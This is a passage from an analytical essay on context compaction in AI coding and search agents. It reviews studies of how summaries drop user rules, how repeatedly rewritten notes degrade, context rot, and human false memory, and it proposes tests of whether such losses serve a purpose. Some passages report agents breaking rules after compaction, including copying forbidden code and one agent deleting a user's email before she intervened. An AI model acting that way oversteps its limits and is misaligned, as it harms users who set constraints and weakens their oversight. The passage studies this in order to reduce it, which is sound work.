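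The rules in ProgramBench provide a test of this explanation. The task requires an original implementation and forbids copying the original program or using the internet. These rules appear only in the first message, and the average number of rules missing from the summary rose from about one in the first summary to 2.65 in the thirtieth.

Some of that increase probably comes from a change in the mix of models being averaged, because GPT-5.3-Codex compacted far more often than Opus 4.6 and so contributes more of the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Opus 4.6. It lost all three rules at once in 80% of its summaries, which Opus 4.6 never did.

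The 44 real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied show the same pattern. Summaries kept 81% of the 269 constraints still in force at compaction. They lost only 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A second model judging the same summaries found somewhat more losses overall but a similar imbalance.

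It is less clear how often these losses led to broken rules. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Either difference could be due to chance. When Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it usually did so before its first compaction, so compaction cannot explain most of its violations.

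### Why saving the history made no difference

The saved-history method should have removed the problem, because it saved everything to disk, including the rules, and the summary gave the agent the file's location. Salle and colleagues do not report how often agents opened the file, but there are good reasons to expect little benefit from having access to it.

The file could raise the scores only if it held something that would improve the finished work. Most of that information was already in the agent's own code and notes, which are shorter and more up to date. A ProgramBench score counts the tests that the new program passes, so recovering a rule would not raise it, and might lower it if the agent would otherwise have copied the original program. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a saved history protects rules.

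The file is also awkward to use. If compaction starts at 160,000 tokens, the saved history is roughly that long, so an agent that read all of it would soon trigger another compaction. The agent could search the file instead, but it would need to know what to search for.

An agent that needs to change a piece of code has to open the file, so it finds out what the code says even if its summary was wrong. The main difficulty with a forgotten rule is that nothing in the work requires the agent to open the old message in which the user stated it. In Wegner's terms, the agent knows that the file of old messages exists but not that it contains anything worth looking up.

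Salle and colleagues also rescored the runs on the two benchmarks where they could detect cheating, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary score stayed about the same regardless of how often an agent had compacted. The new score fell from 0.03 below the task's average with no compactions to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. Runs with more compactions are also longer and give an agent more chances to break a rule, so compaction may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a developer who looked only at the ordinary score would have missed the drop.

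### Rewriting notes with and without the originals

Errors can also build up over repeated compactions. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a similar process in agents that write down general lessons from past tasks and keep revising them. Their experiments compare repeated rewriting with keeping the originals, though they do not involve compaction.

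Many of the experiments use ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without any notes. It then updated its lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solution in front of it. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of the same puzzles. (The abstract says that it failed on 54% of them, but the results show that 54% is roughly the share it solved.)

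Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved tends to exaggerate any later decline, because the model solved some of them by luck. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a larger test ten times, using 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least half the time without notes.

| Notes | Solved in an average run | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
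| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round the average had barely changed, but the model could no longer solve 11 of the 33 puzzles. Luck can't explain this, because a model that solves a puzzle half the time has only about one chance in a thousand of failing it ten times in a row. The model must also have become more reliable on the other 22, which it now solved about 83% of the time (0.551 × 33/22). The lessons apparently helped with some puzzles and misled the model about others, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the average.

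Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 on new puzzles to find out which part of the updating caused the damage. Each version of the procedure used the same solved puzzles in the same order.

| What the model could do with its notes | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Keep no notes | 38.6% |
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
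| Only add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles themselves | 76.6% |

Rewriting lessons was harmful, but the model did better when it could delete lessons than when it could only add them. Seeing earlier lessons also made new ones worse when the model updated its notes after every puzzle, but not when it updated them after every eight. When the solved puzzles came with explanations in words instead of code, the model solved 70.4%, about the same as with lessons it had written without seeing earlier ones. A single round of summarizing may therefore lose little, and later updates may do most of the damage.

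One of their examples shows how a lesson can decay. The original lesson was that, to examine one object with another, an agent should find both and then use the second directly. After many revisions it had become "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which applies to almost any task. The system also counted votes for each lesson to identify good advice, and this lesson's count rose from 28 to 99 over the same period. The votes stayed with the entry after its content had changed.

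Newer models had the same problem to varying degrees. When Zhang and colleagues let four of them manage their own notes without restrictions, all four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 ended at 68%, below the 78% it scored without notes, while Claude Sonnet 5 ended at 48%, still above its original 40%.

These results apply to compaction only in part. Unlike a summary, which has to keep track of one task, a lesson has to be useful in many future ones. The solved puzzles also fitted in the context window, whereas an agent compacts its history because it no longer fits. But the danger of making each version from the last applies to compaction too. A summarizer that received the user's original messages every time could restore a rule that an earlier summary had dropped.

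### What a check needs in order to work

A memory has to be checked against a record that does not depend on it. A witness who prepares for court by rereading his own mistaken statement will only grow more confident in it. Police interview witnesses separately because people who have talked to each other may repeat the same error. Similarly, a model that rereads its own summary may notice a contradiction, but it can't discover a rule the summary left out. Mahr and Csibra make a related point about source monitoring, that a second process is not necessarily more reliable than the one it checks. The saved transcript and the user's own memory can be used to check the summary because neither comes from it.

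Someone also has to consult the record in time. Jenny's worry about the oven gave John a reason to think back. People who expect to forget set alarms or leave a note on the front door. An agent that has lost a rule has no such worry, so something else has to prompt it to check. For example, the program could search the user's messages whenever the agent was about to delete something. The agent would not need to remember the rule, only to recognize that deletion is hard to undo. This would follow the same principle as source monitoring in people, who check more carefully when a mistake would be serious. A user who is watching can also step in, but Summer Yue did so only after her agent had begun deleting her email.

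Even a correction that arrives in time may not last. Warning people that a source has misled them can sometimes help them recover what they originally saw, but Mahr and Csibra report that such warnings have only moderate success. Usually people trust the source less in future but keep what they learned from it.

Agents can respond better to a general warning. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the instructions of a model whose lessons had become faulty. The resulting instructions were to treat the lessons "only as a tentative hint", and the share of old puzzles the model solved rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. Removing the faulty lesson can also work. In an online shopping test, deleting one of an agent's eight lessons, which encouraged it to keep turning pages, raised its successful purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50.

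Neither remedy can restore a missing rule, so somebody has to put it back where the next compaction will not remove it. If the web shop's owner sees that the agent plans to delete exports_old, and she objects, the agent will probably leave the folder alone. But her objection is only a message in the history. Unless the program stores it separately and returns it to the context after each compaction, the next summary may drop it, and the agent may again plan to delete the folder.

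## What would make a summarizer's losses functional?

Better checks would limit the harm from losing a rule, but they would not show that the loss served a purpose. To show that, a defender of the adaptive argument has to say what the agent gains from the loss, and compared with what. There are three possible answers.

- **Tolerated loss:** the agent would do better with the missing information, but space was short and something had to go.
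- **Efficient loss:** no other text of the same length would serve the agent better, although the missing information would still help if there were room for it.
- **Beneficial loss:** the agent does better without the information even when there is room for it.

A summarizer with limited space may drop a detail the agent needs and keep a redundant one. A good summarizer keeps the needed detail and drops one that would have been useful but matters less. It would also drop some details however much space it had. In the web shop example, one of these might be the old test result showing two failures, which could mislead the agent once it has repaired one of them.

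An efficient loss makes room for something more useful, and on Cummins's account that can be a function. But the function would disappear as soon as the window grew. Only a beneficial loss is useful in itself. To find one, researchers have to give the same agent its full history, in a window large enough to hold it, and see whether it does worse than it does with the summary.

A larger window removes only one limit, however. Tokens still cost money, and a model may handle a long text badly even if it fits. Tirmazi and colleagues use "effective context window" for the length at which quality becomes unacceptable. A loss can therefore help today's model but not a later one that reads long texts better.

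### What a short text can preserve

Whether a loss is efficient depends on what the best possible summary could have kept. Tirmazi and colleagues prove a theorem about this by comparing compaction to a message between two people. Alice has the whole history and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question that Alice did not know when she wrote, and has to answer it from her message alone. The length of the shortest message that keeps his error below a chosen level is called the one-way communication complexity of the problem. The theorem states that the shortest adequate summary has exactly this length:

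*B*(ε) = *R*(ε)

Here *B*(ε) is the fewest bits a summary needs to keep the error at or below ε, and *R*(ε) is the fewest Alice's message needs to do the same. The proof is short because any way of writing and reading summaries is also a strategy for Alice and Bob, and vice versa. Known results about messages therefore apply to summaries.

Suppose an agent has listed the 500 outside packages that a program uses, out of about a million (2²⁰) that exist. Later it must say, without error, whether any given package is on the list. The summary must therefore contain enough information to reconstruct the whole list, which takes at least 500 × log₂(2²⁰/500) ≈ 5,500 bits, however well the prompt is written. Writing out a 20-bit code for each package would take 10,000 bits.

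Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that a newly written text can sometimes preserve more information than a selection of old passages. If the history contains some of 1,024 known items, a summary can record which ones are present using one bit per item, or 1,024 bits in total. A method that can only copy items may have to copy all of them at 10 bits each, or 10,240 bits in total.

The theorem covers both the average error and the worst case, which can differ greatly. A summary can answer almost every likely question and still fail on a rare one, such as whether the user has forbidden deletions. The theorem concerns only information, so it doesn't guarantee that a language model can write or read the best summary. It also covers only a single compaction.

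In their test of Anthropic's compaction service, the 15,000 items were web addresses. The summaries described the list's general character, such as the many addresses about Montreal and hockey. Working from these summaries, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong answers 50.5 to 55.5% of the time, compared with about a third for a Bloom filter of the same size, so the loss was not efficient. It was not beneficial either, because the model was wrong only 2% of the time with the full list in its context.

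### Context rot

The main reason to expect beneficial losses is context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its input grows. *Context Rot* (2025), from Chroma, which builds search tools for AI applications, measured this in 18 models using simple tasks that stayed equally difficult as the input grew. In one, the model had to find a sentence in a long text and use it to answer a question. Performance fell with length in every experiment, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning. Adding statements that resembled the right answer lowered performance further.

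Chroma also asked models 306 questions about chat histories that averaged 113,000 tokens. The models did much better when given only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. One model, given a full history, replied that the history contained no dates for two events, although it contained both dates.

But Chroma knew the question when it chose those 300 tokens, and a summarizer doesn't. The comparison therefore shows how much a perfect selection could help, not how much an actual summary does. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Opus 4.8 had an error rate of only 2% with about 500,000 tokens of web addresses in its context, so a newer model can look things up reliably in a very long text.

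Developers already take context rot into account. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends compacting at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some tasks and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones, long before the window is full.

An agent's behavior can depend on what its history contains as well as how long it is. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models questions that required many web searches. The agents often gave up, or offered a wrong answer they were unsure of, long before their context windows were full. Among histories of similar length, these outcomes were generally more common in those with more failed attempts. Telling the agents to keep searching made almost no difference.

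The table shows results on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, when the program either summarized the history or discarded all but the latest tool result at 32,000 tokens.

| Model and method | Correct | Gave up or unsure and wrong | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, full history | 33.8% | 58.2% | 27.7 |
| GLM-4.7, summary | 49.0% | 1.4% | 62.8 |
| GLM-4.7, discarding | 46.0% | 33.6% | 46.3 |
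| Qwen3.5, full history | 35.0% | 53.4% | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.5, summary | 46.6% | 2.4% | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.5, discarding | 44.6% | 19.4% | 40.8 |

This is the best evidence for a beneficial loss. On these questions, the agents with full histories stopped because of what was in their context, since they never ran out of space or turns. They did better when the program removed that content.

The agents with summaries did better, but they also made more than twice as many tool calls. Xia and colleagues conclude that managing the context works by making agents search for longer. A developer could also get more searching by running the agent several times and taking a vote. At equal numbers of tool calls, the best method of managing context beat repeated runs on two benchmarks where agents often gave up, but repeated runs could match or beat it on a third, where agents gave up less. So losing old context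 can help more than extra searching alone. But discarding old results helped nearly as much as summarizing them, so there is little sign that the benefit depends on what the summarizer keeps.

### Hiding old tool results

In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a coding agent, running it on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified in three ways. The first kept the full history. The second replaced tool results more than ten turns old with a short placeholder, but kept the user's request and all the agent's reasoning and actions. The third had a model summarize 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten turns unchanged. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

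| Model | Full history | Old results hidden | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 |

Hiding results roughly halved the cost in four of the five set-ups, and summarizing did about the same. Scores were higher in three set-ups. Chance could explain all of those gains, though Lindenbauer and colleagues take them as a sign that too much context becomes a liability. The only statistically significant differences from the full history are the two declines in the last row. The experiment gives good evidence that these losses save money, but hardly any that they help the agent solve problems.

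It also casts doubt on whether the summarizer's selection adds much. A rule that hides every old tool result without reading them did about as well as a model that selected what to keep. The rule is sensible in software work because tool results made up about 84% of an average turn and an agent can usually get them again. It would also have kept both of the web shop owner's constraints, because they were in her own message. The rule does need to be adjusted for the agent. In a second coding program, keeping ten turns worked badly, but keeping 58 worked well.

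Summaries made some runs longer here too. Qwen3-Coder's runs had 15% more turns with summaries than with the full history, and Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Losing those signs helped the search agents, but in these coding tasks it mostly added to the cost.

### Compacted runs against a longer window

In their work on training summarizers, Li and colleagues tested three versions of GLM-4.5-Air, each with compaction in an 80,000-token window and without it in a 160,000-token window. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the standard deviation over three evaluations.

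| Version | SWE-bench Verified, compacted | SWE-bench Verified, long window | Terminal-Bench 2.0, compacted | Terminal-Bench 2.0, long window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 59.5 ± 1.6 | 21.3 ± 1.6 | 20.6 ± 2.1 |
| Trained without compaction | 62.8 ± 2.8 | 64.0 ± 0.8 | 23.2 ± 2.8 | 22.1 ± 1.4 |
| Trained with compaction | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 61.8 ± 1.5 | 26.2 ± 2.1 | 24.2 ± 1.4 |

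In the last row, the same model scored 66.4% when it lost part of its history and 61.8% when it didn't. This looks like a beneficial loss, but there are two other explanations.

One difference is the token budget. An agent that can compact three times can fill an 80,000-token window four times, for a total of about 320,000 tokens, twice as many as the agent with the long window. Li and colleagues partly remove this difference by also reporting a result with at most one compaction, or about 160,000 tokens in total. The model trained with compaction still solved 65.3%.

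The other is practice, since this model had trained on compacted histories and never on a window of 160,000 tokens, while the model trained without compaction had trained with the long window. On SWE-bench Verified, each did better in the conditions it had trained in, although the second model's gap of 1.2 points is within the variation between evaluations. A fairer comparison tests each model in its own training conditions with the same budget. The first model then scores 65.3% with one compaction and the second scores 64.0% with the long window, a difference too small to mean much.

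Jiang and colleagues compared agents with equal token budgets. The compacting agent could fill a 32,000-token window four times, while the long-window agent could fill a 128,000-token window once. After training, the compacting agent answered 62.8% of the search questions and the long-window agent answered 63.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, they solved 51.1% and 55.5%, respectively. The long-window agent did at least as well even though it had trained on task success alone, without the additional signal that helped the compacting agent.

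In several other tests, losing history did harm. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks for up to 12 hours with a context window of either 200,000 or a million tokens, and could keep files and notes in both cases. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and still 4.4 points higher after twelve. Extra room does not always matter so much. The two models with million-token windows that Salle and colleagues tested each scored about the same at every compaction threshold.

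*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates the length of the context from the number of steps in a task. Each time the number of steps doubled, an agent's odds of success fell by about 36% with its history unaltered and by about 50% with its context compressed. Padding the history with extra text also lowered success, but did not make success fall faster as tasks grew. This is evidence against context rot as the main reason these agents failed at longer tasks.

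*CompAct-Bench* (2026) starts from successful runs, compacts the history partway through and has an agent finish the task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 68.5% of the time, and twelve models averaged 56.7%. These figures can't show a benefit from compaction, because every original run had succeeded. Some of the shortfall may also have other causes, since an agent that succeeded once might fail on a second attempt even with its full history.

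Across these tests, the benefits of losing information seem real but limited. They are clearest when an agent has accumulated failures that make it less likely to keep trying. In long coding tasks, the best-matched comparisons show either no clear difference or an advantage for keeping the full history.

### People who remember more

Researchers can't give a person a larger memory for an experiment, but people with highly superior autobiographical memory come close to having one. They can recall what they did on almost any day since mid-childhood. Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013), in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, tested 20 of them and 38 others of similar age and sex. Of the verifiable details that people with this ability recall, 97% are correct.

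False memories do not come only from a shortage of stored detail, since people with unusually detailed memories had about as many as other people. After studying lists of related words, they falsely recognized 70.3% of the related words missing from the lists, compared with 70.8% for the others, although they correctly recognized more of the words they had studied (76.6% against 64.8%).

In a second test, participants saw photographs of two crimes and later read accounts with six false details. The people with superior memory accepted 2.65 of these on average, and the others 1.92, but they were no more likely to insist that they had seen the false details in the photographs. In a third test, 20% of the people with superior memory and 29% of the others reported having seen nonexistent film of a plane crash on 11 September 2001, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

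These results suggest that false memories come from how people reconstruct the past and not just from how much they have forgotten, which fits the by-product claim well. But people with this ability are only partly free of the usual limits on memory. The ability is exclusive to autobiographical memory, according to *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, a systematic review, and Patihis and colleagues note that these people score about average on ordinary laboratory memory tasks. The word lists therefore did not test the kind of memory in which they excel.

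The study also does not show that forgetting is beneficial. That would require evidence that people who remember more are worse at something because of it. There is a hint of this in the first reported case, a woman who described her remembering as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". One person's distress is a reason to investigate, but it's not evidence that ordinary forgetting improves anyone's thinking.

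### Five conditions and how to test them

A summarizer's losses would be functional in the sense the adaptive argument requires only if three conditions held, each of which researchers could test.

1. **The loss brings a benefit.** Take a session just after a compaction, restore one missing item and let the agent continue many times with and without it. The window must have room for the item, and the version without it should contain neutral text of the same length, so that only the content differs. The loss is beneficial if the agent does worse with the item restored. To detect a difference between 60% and 65% success reliably, a researcher would need about 1,500 continuations of each version.

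2. **The loss is there because of that benefit.** Train two copies of a summarizer on the same tasks. For one copy, have the program delete old test logs from every summary before the agent reads it, so that leaving them out no longer helps the agent. If both copies learn to omit the logs equally often, the benefit does not explain the omission. For a prompted summarizer, developers could repeat their choice between wordings in the same two conditions.

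3. **What is lost changes when the stakes change.** Give the summarizer two histories that differ in a single fact. In one, the folder exports_old holds the only copy of the shop's old invoices, and in the other, a program recreates it every night. The rule about asking before deleting should survive more often in the first. For a trained summarizer, researchers should also raise the penalty for a wrong deletion, retrain it and see whether it keeps such rules more often.

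The first two conditions would give a loss a selected-effects function. The third is needed because the fourth premise of the adaptive argument is that the harm from losses shaped them, and a summarizer could learn to drop useless logs without any sensitivity to harm. Fixed compaction triggers don't respond even to the state of the task, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), which also observes that compacting at regular intervals often erases information the agent is still using.

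A functional loss can still be bad for users, such as when a summarizer drops rules and so helps agents finish sooner. Users should welcome a functional loss if it meets two more conditions.

4. **The objective counts the users' harms.** Score two runs that are identical except that in one the agent deletes the folder without asking. The score should fall, and by an amount that reflects what the folder was worth to the user.

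5. **Someone can find and correct the errors.** Remove a rule from a summary on purpose. Then record how often the agent, the program or the user notices before any damage, and whether the correction survives the next compaction.

The table applies the conditions to a summarizer that is only prompted, one trained on task success (like Li and colleagues') and one trained to preserve behaviour (like Jiang and colleagues').

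| Condition | Prompted | Trained on task success | Trained to preserve behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss brings a benefit | Yes for some search agents, unclear for coding | Possible, but budget and practice may explain the gain | Not shown; the full history did as well or better |
| It is there because of the benefit | Only if developers chose the wording for that reason | Plausible for common details, but nobody has isolated one | Unlikely, since training discourages losses that change behaviour |
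| It changes with the stakes | Slightly, when users stress a rule | Only if the stakes affect success; untested | Only if they change what the agent would do; untested |
| The objective counts users' harms | Only if developers look for them | Only harms that make the run fail | Mostly harms that the full history would have prevented |
| Someone can correct errors | Depends on the program and the user | The same | The same, since the comparison with the full history ends with training |

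No summarizer in the table clearly meets all five conditions. Preserving the agent's behaviour is the most promising aim for users, but it fits the adaptive argument least well because it discourages beneficial losses as well as harmful ones.

Under this measure, preserving the agent's behaviour also includes preserving its faults. Suppose an agent with its full history would ignore the rule and delete the folder nine times in ten. A summary that drops the rule and leads to the same behaviour has no distortion. A given shift in probabilities also counts equally whether the choice is trivial, such as naming a file, or serious, such as deleting a company's accounts. The reward for task success can correct some of this, but only where the fault makes the agent fail.

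### Are the conditions too strict?

A defender could object that human memory has never passed such tests. Psychologists have not shown that false memories became rarer where they were more dangerous, or that people would think worse if they forgot less. If human memory errors can be called adaptive without this evidence, it seems unfair to require it for a summarizer.

The objection is right about the evidence, but psychologists have supported the by-product claim well. That claim doesn't have to meet these conditions, because it doesn't require the errors to be useful or to respond to the harm they do. A defender can make the same modest claim about summarizers, and would then need to show only that compaction is useful and that its losses come with it. Anyone who calls the losses themselves functional is claiming more than psychologists have established about people, and needs more evidence.

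Evidence is also much easier to get for a summarizer than for human memory. A researcher can save an agent's session, restore one detail the summary dropped, and rerun the session a thousand times to see what the agent does. Nobody can do this with a person, so indirect evidence about human memory is often all there is, and it is reasonable to accept it. There is less reason to accept an analogy for a summarizer when a direct test would take a few days of computing.

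The last two conditions are demands on developers, who choose a summarizer that other people will depend on, rather than requirements for having a function. Nobody chose human memory, so there is nobody to ask to make it account for the people harmed by eyewitnesses' errors. Some products face comparable demands that don't depend on any claim about function. For example, a car's brakes have to be safe for the people who rely on them, whatever the history of their design.

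A summarizer can also be worth using even if none of its losses are functional, because a tolerated loss can be better than an agent that has to stop when its window is full. The model that Li and colleagues trained solved 66.4% of the problems in an 80,000-token window with at most three compactions, compared with 59.1% with none.
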